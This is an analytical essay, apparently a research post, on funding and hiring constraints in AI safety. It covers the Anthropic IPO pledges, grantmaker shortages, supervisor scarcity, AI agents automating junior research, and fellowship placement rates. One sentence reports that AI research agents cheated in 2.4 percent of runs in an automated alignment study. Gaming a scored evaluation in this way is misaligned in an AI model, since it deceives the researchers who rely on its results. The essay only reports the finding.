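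Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator's ranking. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and to hold further rounds about every three months. One round could give away about half as much as the Long-Term Future Fund did in nine years.

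So small projects may soon have more money available than before, but the changeover has left gaps. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. Giving What We Can, which directs donations to funds it has vetted, relied on these two funds to reduce catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, ready for evaluation. From October 2026, Giving What We Can will therefore hold most of the money it receives until it finishes further evaluations in early 2027.

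### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Ransohoff argued in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars in charitable capital would soon become available. She estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, later projected about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

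Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Three pools of its shares are meant for charity:

- The seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL valued this at $112 billion at the offer price.
- Employees have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion, and the company may add about $53 billion in matching gifts. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* takes these estimates from TechCrunch. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff.
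- Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 5 percent of the company, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.

Together these come to nearly $270 billion on paper, but little of it can pay a salary yet. The sale rules below come from Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* for staff and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* for founders.

| When | Who | How much they may sell or transfer |
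|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Staff | 10 percent |
| After the first quarterly results | Staff | Another 35 percent |
| Later | Most staff | The rest, through sales planned in advance |
| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | Founders | Up to 29 percent |
| Mid-November 2027 at the latest | Founders | The rest |

Many employees must wait 60 days after setting up a sales plan before they can sell any shares. The Associated Press reported that many can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A nonprofit deciding in November 2026 whether to hire someone can hope for this money but can't yet budget for much of it.

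The amounts also change with the share price. The shares closed 17.1 percent above the offer price on Thursday, their first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that they fell to $88.30 by Friday's close. The founders' pledge was therefore worth about $131 billion at Thursday's close and $119 billion at Friday's. The difference is about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI work that year.

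A pledge also does not oblige anyone to give on a particular date. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' promise is voluntary and revocable. Two advisers to wealthy technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), judged that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, a similar promise made by many billionaires since 2010, "looks underwhelming." In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor noted that the rich have tended to give 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year, while Ransohoff's estimate assumes around 10 percent. The same contributor thought her estimate might also turn out far too low.

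AI safety will get only part of whatever donors give. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use its fund for other kinds of giving. The only use it has named so far is dealing with AI's effects on jobs, to which it has committed $200 million. Global health and animal welfare groups are also preparing for the money. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes proposals for new vaccines and for spending $50 billion a year effectively. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more donors to follow.

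On the other hand, Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go toward making the transition to advanced AI go well, and TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions also pointed to AI safety research as a likely recipient. Even a small share of this money would be large for the field. As a cautious estimate, suppose donors give 1.5 percent a year instead of 10, which cuts Ransohoff's lower figure from $37 billion to about $5.6 billion. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety, and half of that tenth pays for staff at $250,000 each, it would support about 1,100 people, as many as McAleese counted in the whole field.

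A field that hires on this basis would be vulnerable to a fall in AI share prices. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Nonprofits that expanded on FTX's money lost that funding when FTX collapsed, and some of the new jobs could be just as insecure.

### Whether the shortage is of grantmakers

Before a foundation's money can pay a salary, someone has to find the project, assess it and persuade the foundation to support it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world did this full-time for AI safety. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The estimate rises to 70 to 90 if it includes program leaders, advisers and people in related roles. He expected the field's grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which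 is $17 million to $33 million or more per full-time grantmaker.

During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also thought more grantmakers would attract more money, since donors are more willing to give if someone can find good projects for them. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year."

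Both men were encouraging people to become grantmakers, and Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, so they had reason to stress the shortage. But Hazell also described good proposals that his former employer had failed to fund, which is an unflattering thing to report.

The shortage partly reflects how Coefficient Giving chooses to use its staff. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that grantmakers could spend more time identifying gaps, designing projects to fill them and recruiting founders. Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. Its staff could presumably fund more salaries if they went back to assessing applications, but Coefficient Giving evidently expects the projects it designs to be worth more.

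Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't reconcile this shortage with what he saw. He named five organizations, including MATS and the research groups METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two and grants millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgments about which groups are good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

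Muehlhauser replied that a good organization might still lack money for several reasons. It might want funders other than Coefficient Giving, whose money is easier to get. It might have worthwhile uses for more money that don't meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Coefficient Giving might also have funded it recently and lack the time to look again, or might have put it in a queue. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

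In all of these cases, the organization could hire someone if a different donor gave it the money, so its director can't easily tell a shortage of grantmakers from a shortage of money. The difference matters to donors, because an extra $200,000 might pay for a researcher if given to the organization but might go unspent if given to Coefficient Giving. The researcher may still not be worth the money, and Coefficient Giving thinks projects below its funding bar are not.

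Another commenter doubted that there were too few grantmakers. The commenter extrapolated from McAleese's figures to 1,400 people in the field, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 people per grantmaker. That doesn't sound like an impossible workload, since many of those 28 work at companies or in government and need no grant, and many others are at organizations whose grants only need renewing. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work in AI safety if someone funded them. Nobody knows that number, but if the aim is to create new organizations, the current size of the field is a poor guide to how many grantmakers it needs.

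Parikh thinks that spending billions of dollars well is limited less by evaluators' hours than by the field's weakness at noticing important considerations that others have missed and acting on them quickly. He argues that full-time grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply enough to back a promising but unpopular idea, because they spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. For this reason, the Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on people who made grants alongside other work.

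Neither side thinks the main problem is too little money, and their views on grantmaking staff overlap. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help a lot with small grants, which are the kind his own fund made. Hazell and Muehlhauser want grantmakers who can work out what the field is missing, as well as people to review large numbers of applications. The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone can learn to identify what the field is missing while working as a full-time grantmaker.

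Hiring more grantmakers may also be slow. Muehlhauser says that people straight out of university have done well in general roles at Coefficient Giving, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size within a year, and she suspects that growing any faster would lower its quality. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests having specialists in the field identify problems and design projects, so that grantmakers would only need to decide whether a particular person could carry out the plan. At present, an applicant has to do both and also show that they are the right person to run the project, and a grantmaker has to judge all of this at once.

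### Who is still short of money

Lack of money most clearly limits positions for individuals and small new projects. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, but many large funders don't make grants that small. Someone who wants to start an organization may face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead. Applicants who can't wait for a slow funding decision may start a doctorate or take another job. Few of these grants would pay for a salaried position immediately, and many would support someone while they look for a job, but a project that never gets its first grant won't be able to hire people two years later.

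Money is also short for the kinds of projects that Coefficient Giving, probably the source of most philanthropic money in the field, won't fund. Hazell says grantmakers sometimes can't fund work they believe in because a donor objects or their organization has other constraints. This was rarely a problem for him, but he knew people for whom it had been a much bigger one. Neither he nor Żurek lists the excluded projects, so it is hard to estimate how many positions this affects.

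Some of Lightcone Commons' money could help here, because it can go to individuals, for-profit companies, groups outside the United States and American nonprofits that lobby. The Transformative AI Fund can support many of the same people, and EA Funds is trying to reduce the legal friction that Parikh complained about. How much these funders help will depend on how quickly they decide and how much they raise.

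These shortages are small compared with the money already in the field. The gap that the Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2023 would come to about $7.7 million over a full year, less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI work in 2026. Premise 2 is therefore probably false now for the field as a whole, although it still holds for a nonprofit that has a good candidate and a supervisor but no funder willing or able to pay the salary.

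## Why organizations with money leave candidates unhired

When an AI safety nonprofit has money for a junior researcher but hires nobody, the usual explanation is that its senior researchers have no time to supervise a newcomer. Most of the evidence for this comes from John Teichman, who conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025.

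MATS picked the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. They included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so Teichman's findings on governance are weaker. He also reported overall impressions without counting answers, so a reader can't tell whether five or twenty interviewees described a shortage of supervisors.

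MATS was asking for donations when it published the results, and it benefits from the finding that employers use fellowships to observe candidates. But the main finding, that employers can't absorb the juniors they already have, is more believable because it is awkward for an organization that mostly trains juniors.

### How a shortage of supervisors limits junior hiring

According to Teichman, a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse, and an organization that grows too fast can overwhelm its few seniors. Organizations therefore look for people who can choose their own research questions and do useful work almost immediately. A poor hire would waste a supervisor's time, so managers also want strong evidence before they commit. They trust a respected researcher who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications.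 References from professors help little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant."

This caution can prolong the shortage that causes it. Most people learn to work independently by first working under someone who corrects them. If employers won't hire juniors, fewer people will be able to supervise in a few years. This prediction is an inference, since Teichman didn't follow candidates over time. Fellowships reduce the effect by giving people supervised work without a job, but some employers told him that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a fellow can work alone.

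Even fellowships need many mentors. MATS has more than 50 mentors for cohorts of more than 100 fellows, or about two fellows per mentor, although mentoring a fellow can take as little as an hour a week.

Other figures from MATS fit the explanation less well. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to mentor there were growing by half each year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by a quarter. In the comments, he added that MATS had accepted 27 percent of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 program, down from all of them in summer 2022. If employers lacked only people willing to supervise, hiring should have grown faster.

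Many of those volunteers may not be good enough. In September 2026 MATS advertised for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* to headhunt mentors, so it evidently wanted better ones than most of those who applied. But someone MATS rejects as a mentor might still supervise a junior employee adequately, so the scarcity of supervisors depends partly on how good employers think a supervisor has to be.

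Teichman also found an exception at some larger, well-established organizations, where internal headcount limits kept teams from hiring even when they clearly had the capacity to grow. A safety team at a rich company can have a good candidate and a free supervisor but no permission to hire, and neither a donation nor more training would help. He didn't say how many organizations were in this position.

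AI companies also have jobs that few fellows could get. Teichman distinguishes research on safety methods from building those methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The product work requires senior software skills and knowledge of the company's systems, so companies often give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

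Poor recruitment may explain some of the remaining vacancies. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that the people who run hiring rounds often have no expertise in recruitment and no clear description of a good candidate, so they become afraid of hiring the wrong person and favor people they know. Teichman's explanation also predicts a preference for familiar candidates, so that preference doesn't show which explanation is right. If an organization had supervisors with time for new staff and still hired slowly, that would support the commenter's explanation.

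### The roles that are hard to fill

Junior researchers are the one group that the field trains in large numbers. Employers have more trouble finding four other kinds of people.

Research managers don't have to be great researchers, according to 80,000 Hours, which suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well. However, in *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to five years of experience in project management, people management, technical research, governance or mentoring. A fellow who came straight from university wouldn't qualify, though one who had managed projects first might.

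Senior operations staff are scarce for a different reason. Żurek, who interviewed five of them, reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission. She thinks organizations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but program managers usually need to know AI safety already. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could help a leading organization without much direct experience of AI.

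Employers may cause some of this shortage by looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A reader found this astounding and pointed to the environmental and labor movements, which have employed such people for decades. Żurek had meant that employers have no obvious group to approach, a problem that a good recruiter could at least reduce.

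AI companies and regulators want security specialists, but Żurek found very few programs that train them. She was unsure how long the demand would last, given how quickly AI models are improving at security work.

People who combine policy and technical skills are also hard to find. Teichman heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They can learn some of this by reading, but learning to build relationships and judge political timing usually takes time inside government. The evidence here is thin because Żurek relied partly on unpublished data and called governance the part of the field she was least sure about.

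These sources agree partly because they all drew on Kidd. 80,000 Hours based its list on a conversation with him, and he gave Teichman direction for his study. Żurek warned that most of her review relied heavily on Kidd and MATS. She also cites BlueDot research that found a shortage of senior researchers, so the claim doesn't depend on MATS alone.

### Whether the field lacks organizations and founders

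EA Funds argues that the field lacks organizations. Donors can spend money on AI safety only if organizations exist to hire people and run projects, but the field has many programs for training people and few for starting organizations. Kidd thinks AI safety gives researchers more status than founders, and often more pay, and that it attracts cautious people who are less inclined to start something risky.

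Kidd wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. At the current rate of 25 percent a year, it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 33 percent a year, which is not far from the current trend. Hundredfold growth would require about 78 percent a year and probably many new employers.

There is little direct evidence that founders are scarce. Żurek found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, and no incubator that had published anything on a shortage of promising founders. She guessed that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought it might already have enough and lack the means to support them. Kidd called his own post "a lot of hot takes" and noted that he had founded an organization himself. EA Funds was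 raising money to support new organizations.

The number of founders also depends on how hard it is to start an organization. Żurek points out that founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or raise money, and that they usually build it through a research career. Someone who would run an organization well but isn't a strong researcher may never get to start one.

A critic of Kidd's post replied that the field could grow without new founders, because existing employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could hire large numbers of people. The critic still wanted more organizations, provided their founders had thought deeply about the field's problems. Otherwise, the critic expected many of them to build and sell training environments to AI companies, which might make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150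 organizations that he thought promoted safety. The critic expected many more of these startups, because the business had only recently become very profitable.

It would also take many new organizations to employ most of the fellows looking for work. In the middle case above, about 980 of them have no suitable opening. If founders start 25 organizations a year and each hires five juniors in its first year (both figures are guesses), doubling the number of founders would add 125 places, enough for about one in eight of those 980.

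### Whether AI will replace junior researchers

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies already use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to build entire product features. Senior engineers notice when the resulting code is badly designed, but junior engineers often accept bad code that someone has to rewrite later. The tools may therefore widen the gap between what senior and junior engineers can contribute.

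In its 2024 interviews, MATS Research found that technical organizations with fewer than ten staff most wanted people who could run experiments quickly, followed by machine learning engineers. By late 2025 employers still wanted experimenters, but Teichman says AI companies were increasingly looking for ones with excellent judgment about what to try. That shift would hurt the people small employers usually recruit. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, so it is unclear how well employers forecast their own needs.

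Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI was rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research. He thought people would probably still be needed for at least another 18 months to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. He concluded that the field should stop funding people for their ability to run experiments.

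Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much of this work AI agents can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and received a score after each attempt.

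For comparison, 28 researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues interpret the study as supporting a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

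Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computers used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. On problems with a reliable score, agents may therefore replace some of the thinking done by people with a few years' experience, as well as the work of carrying out the ideas.

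Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model use to work on the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

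The agents started with sensible ideas but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the quality unambiguously poor. A rerun of one project with a different model failed in nearly all the same ways.

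Both studies suggest that AI can do much of the coding and experimental work that organizations hire juniors to do. Neither study measured hiring, so they don't show whether employers have hired fewer juniors. A junior who can tell that a dataset is too small to answer the question still has a skill that the agents in Kirgis's study lacked. Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, though, and newer models may have that skill too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

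In an organization short of supervisors, junior researchers and AI agents also compete for senior researchers' attention. Someone has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated. If checking agents takes less time than teaching a junior researcher, an employer may choose the agents even when it has money for a salary, but it would then have fewer people who could become supervisors later.

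### Whether money could have prevented the shortage

Supervisors and new organizations cost money too, so today's shortage of them may result from an earlier shortage of funding. If a nonprofit had been able to afford to hire a junior researcher in 2023, that researcher would now have about three years' experience, enough to meet the minimum for MATS's research manager post.

The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall in 2023 gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It was about $7.7 million over a year, enough to have paid about 50 people $150,000 each. If half of them had stayed and now supervised four juniors each, there would be 100 more junior places, about a tenth of the 980 missing in the middle case. These assumptions are generous, because the fund mostly made short grants. But other nonprofits lost money when FTX collapsed, so the total effect could be several times larger.

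Some of the earlier shortage was a choice. Kidd says grantmakers sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, and he mentions an influential 2022 memo warning that rapid expansion would lower the field's quality. More money might not have changed those decisions.

Even if a lack of money caused much of the shortage, more money can't end it immediately. Research managers are probably the quickest to add, because employers can recruit them from other fields. CBAI, a Boston-area nonprofit that runs fellowships, lists a salary of $100,000 to $145,000 a year in *Research Manager, AI Safety*, and another copy of the advertisement offers $5,000 for referring a successful candidate. MATS set an October 20 deadline for people who wanted to start in January 2027. Raising the money, then recruiting and training a research manager, might take six months to a year. Many of these managers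 would work at fellowships, however, where they would supervise fellows rather than junior employees.

A new organization would probably take one to two years to employ several juniors, because its founder first has to raise money and hire people who can supervise them. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organizations to use the coming donations well. An organization that gets its first grant now may only just be ready by then.

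Senior researchers take longest to train. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) requires at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry, and someone who sets a research agenda also needs good judgment about research. A person who finishes a fellowship this year and finds a job soon afterwards might be ready to lead a team in three to five years. Employers could get senior people sooner by recruiting from universities or other parts of the technology industry.

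## What share of fellows go on to work in AI safety

MATS reports that 75 percent of the alumni who finished before 2026 are working in AI safety or security. That is surprisingly high if two to four fellows are looking for work for every suitable opening, because most of them should then end up without a job in AI safety. One reason is that MATS is very selective, so its fellows probably get a large share of the openings. Another is that people can work in AI safety without a paid position, for example by living on a grant or studying for a doctorate.

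A fellowship's placement rate is the share of its alumni who work in AI safety at a stated time afterwards. The rate can vary by tens of percentage points depending on which alumni are included, how much time has passed and what counts as AI safety work.

### How the definition changes the figure

In spring 2024, 36 MATS fellows began a four-month extension of their research. About five months after it ended, MATS asked them what they were doing, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a doctorate, three had found work at established organizations and three had no work. One had co-founded a safety organization, and another was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. These counts are converted from percentages.

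Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS put the share working at technical safety organizations at 6 percent, or one person. The other two jobs at established organizations may have been of a different kind. One fellow, for instance, had joined a leading AI company in a technical role that had nothing to do with safety. Depending on the definition, the placement rate for these 18 people could be any of the following:

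| What counts as a placement | People | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety-related work, even part-time | 15 | 83% |
| Full-time work on AI safety | 11 | 61% |
| A job at an established organization, or founding one | 4 | 22% |
| A job at a technical safety organization | 1 | 6% |

The share with a paid position was probably between 6 and 22 percent, depending on what the three jobs were and whether the founder drew a salary. With so few people, one more job would raise the rate by almost 6 points, and the 18 who didn't reply may have done better or worse. Still, most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

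Whether to count independent research depends on what the figure is for. An independent researcher with a six-month grant is using their training, so it hasn't been wasted. But they don't have a job and may be applying for one, so a count of the jobs available to fellows should leave them out.

Doctorates are also hard to classify. A student whose thesis is about AI safety may do several years of useful research on a university stipend, while another may return to an unrelated thesis and think about safety only in their spare time. Some surveys count internships as employment, although they usually end within months. Fellows who take another fellowship are still trying to stay in the field, but an employer has not necessarily hired them.

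The share also depends on when fellows are surveyed. MATS reports that 75 of the 98 fellows in its summer 2025 program continued into a six-month extension. A survey that autumn would have found at least three-quarters of the cohort doing AI safety research, even if no employer had hired any of them. A survey a year later would better measure how many had found jobs, since most of the extensions would have ended.

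### The 2024 MATS survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, a response rate of 46 percent, which implies about 156 alumni. Of those who responded, 49 percent described themselves as working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it has harmful aims). Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78 percent of respondents, or 56 people.

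Respondents chose their own categories, which covered very different situations. The examples that MATS called representative included a first-year graduate student continuing research from the program, the co-founder of a for-profit safety company, and someone working on a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program. One alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS did not publish which category each person chose.

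The line between safety work and work that makes AI more capable was also blurred. Three alumni ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities", though two answered too late for the published statistics. According to descriptions MATS published, one worked on both alignment and pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model) at Anthropic, and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety, which many people would count as safety work.

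Since the program, 54 percent of survey respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 percent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If all of them gave details, that is about 25 people, or 35 percent of respondents. Some of these jobs may have been outside AI safety. The 49 percent in work or internships must therefore include at least ten people who got there another way, perhaps by founding an organization, returning to a university or going through a mentor. Because 39 percent of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations, some of those counted as being in the field were probably still looking for a position.

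The larger problem is the 84 alumni who didn't answer. The share of all alumni in the field was

(56 + the number of the other 84 who were in the field) ÷ 156

If none of the 84 people who didn't answer was in the field, the share was 36 percent, and if all of them were, it was 90 percent. The same calculation for the 35 people in work or internships gives 22 to 76 percent. Both ranges are wide because they cover every possibility for the people who didn't answer. The table adds some less extreme possibilities.

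| How the 84 compared with those who answered | Any alignment work | Employed or interning |
|---|---|---|
| None was in the field | 36% | 22% |
| Half as likely to be | 57% | 36% |
| Three-quarters as likely | 67% | 42% |
| Equally likely | 78% | 49% |
| All were in the field | 90% | 76% |

The true shares were probably somewhat below 78 and 49 percent. People who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about alignment careers, and those who have had a year of rejections may not want to. Alumni with demanding jobs may also ignore surveys, which could make the reported shares too low, but this effect would have to be strong to cancel out the others.

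The bottom of the range is much less plausible than the middle. The share would be as low as 36 percent only if all 84 were outside the field, even though they had passed the same selection and had the same training as the people who answered. MATS's later figures also make this hard to believe.

### MATS's later figures

When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where every alumnus went, since most of this information is public. This research would largely solve the problem of missing answers, and the figures MATS has published since may come from it.

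In its call for applications in autumn 2025, MATS said that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its next call, for summer 2026, it again gave a figure of about 80 percent, but did not limit it to those who had graduated before 2025. By then MATS had trained 446 fellows. These included the summer 2025 cohort, most of whom had gone straight into extensions. Either MATS counted people on extensions as working in AI safety, or it repeated the older figure without the date limit.

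In mid-2026, the MATS home page still gave the figure as 80 percent, now for 527 researchers. Later that year, MATS changed it to 75 percent of alumni from before 2026. MATS did not explain in any of these places how it had counted, or whether the 75 or 80 percent included independent researchers and doctoral students. The later figures also cover a broader category, safety and security, whereas the 2024 survey asked about "alignment/control". A fellow who went on to protect an AI company's servers might therefore count now but might not have ticked the alignment box in 2024.

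The fall from 80 to 75 percent may mean very little. If MATS rounds to the nearest 5 percent, the true change could be less than one point. Newer graduates may also have had less time to find work. Suppose 260 people finished before 2025 and 186 during 2025. If 80 percent of the earlier group still worked in AI safety, an overall rate of 75 percent would mean that about 68 percent of the newer group did too. But earlier graduates leaving the field could produce the same overall rate.

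That figure of 260 is an estimate, because MATS doesn't state how many people had graduated before 2025. Subtracting the 98 fellows of summer 2025 from 446 leaves 348, some of whom were in the winter 2024–25 program. If that program had 60 to 100 people, which is a guess, about 250 to 290 alumni had finished before 2025. Eighty percent of them would be 200 to 230 people.

These numbers can narrow the range for the first four programs. About 156 of the earlier alumni came from those programs and the other 94 to 134 from the two that followed. For the overall rate to reach 80 percent, at least 63 to 68 percent of the first four cohorts must have been working in AI safety in 2025, even if all the later alumni were. This assumes that MATS's figure is correct, and it applies to 2025 and uses a broader definition. But it suggests that the share of those cohorts in any kind of alignment work in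 2024 was closer to two-thirds or three-quarters than to a third.

The share with paid positions is less certain. According to MATS, the 80 percent included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, several safety nonprofits "and more". If all of these people had graduated before 2025, roughly 70 to 80 percent of pre-2025 alumni had a place at some organization, far more than the 49 percent in work or internships in 2024. They had had longer to look, and employers had grown. Some of the places may also have been contracts, further fellowships or doctorates, which MATS doesn't list separately. More than half of pre-2025 alumni probably have paid positions, but the share could be well below 75 percent.

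MATS also reported that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded AI safety or security startups that were still active, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, another research group. That would be 25 to 29 people in the group estimated above, presumably already counted in the 80 percent. A founder may go without a salary for some time.

MATS uses these figures to attract applicants, so it has a reason to choose a generous definition. But it also lowered its headline number, and it corrected its 2024 report after noticing that it had included two people from outside the cohorts it was studying. The missing definition is a bigger concern than a possible miscount.

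### Clay's data on nine fellowships

Similarly, Christopher Clay, who doesn't present his work on behalf of any of these programs, estimated that about 80 percent of alumni of the nine late-stage fellowships were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He collected 647 profiles for his review, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal.

Clay warned that he had made the estimate very quickly and that readers should treat it as rough. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged for himself whether each person's work counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His dataset also included current fellows, and he didn't say how he had treated them.

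Clay could only find people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he thought were a third to a half of all alumni. If he covered half, and 80 percent of those worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be from 40 to 90 percent. If he covered a third, the range would be 27 to 93 percent. These bounds are about as wide as those for the MATS survey, even though Clay looked at nine times as many people. A larger sample doesn't help much when so many alumni are missing from it for reasons that may be related to their careers.

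A reader pointed out, for example, that people who have left AI safety may stop listing a fellowship that means nothing to their new employer. Senior people in the field may also stop listing it, to avoid messages from strangers, but the reader thought this was less common. If the reader is right, the true rate is below 80 percent.

Clay found it somewhat reassuring that his overall figure matched MATS's own. But about a third of his profiles came from MATS, so the other fellowships would also have to average around 80 percent for his figure to be right. Clay agreed that it would be surprising if they all kept as many people in the field as MATS did. He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at the leading AI companies outside dedicated safety teams. Some of them may still work on safety, so whether to count them is a matter of opinion.

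### Anthropic's fellows and other programs

Anthropic has hired over 35 percent of past fellows to work full-time on AI safety. This figure is much easier to interpret, because full-time safety work is close to a paid position and the company knows whom it has hired. But it covers only one employer, so 35 percent is a minimum for the program's placement rate. Anthropic says it has also supported "many more fellows" to work full-time on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

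If 150 of the program's 200 or more fellows have finished, Anthropic has hired more than 50 of them since early 2025. McAleese guessed that the whole company had only 40 technical safety staff in September 2025, so either its safety teams have grown very quickly or his guess was too low. Either way, the field would have more jobs than in the middle case of the earlier table.

Anthropic's rate can't be a guide to other fellowships, though, because its program doubles as a job trial. A small nonprofit that runs a fellowship may have no jobs to offer its fellows, however good they are.

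BlueDot Impact used a more complete method to follow up a 2022 AI alignment course that two of its staff had previously run at another organization. It began with all 342 people offered a place, including any who never attended. From their applications, it judged that 18, or 5 percent, were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for each person online, sent out a survey in January 2024 and concluded that 123, or 36 percent, were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

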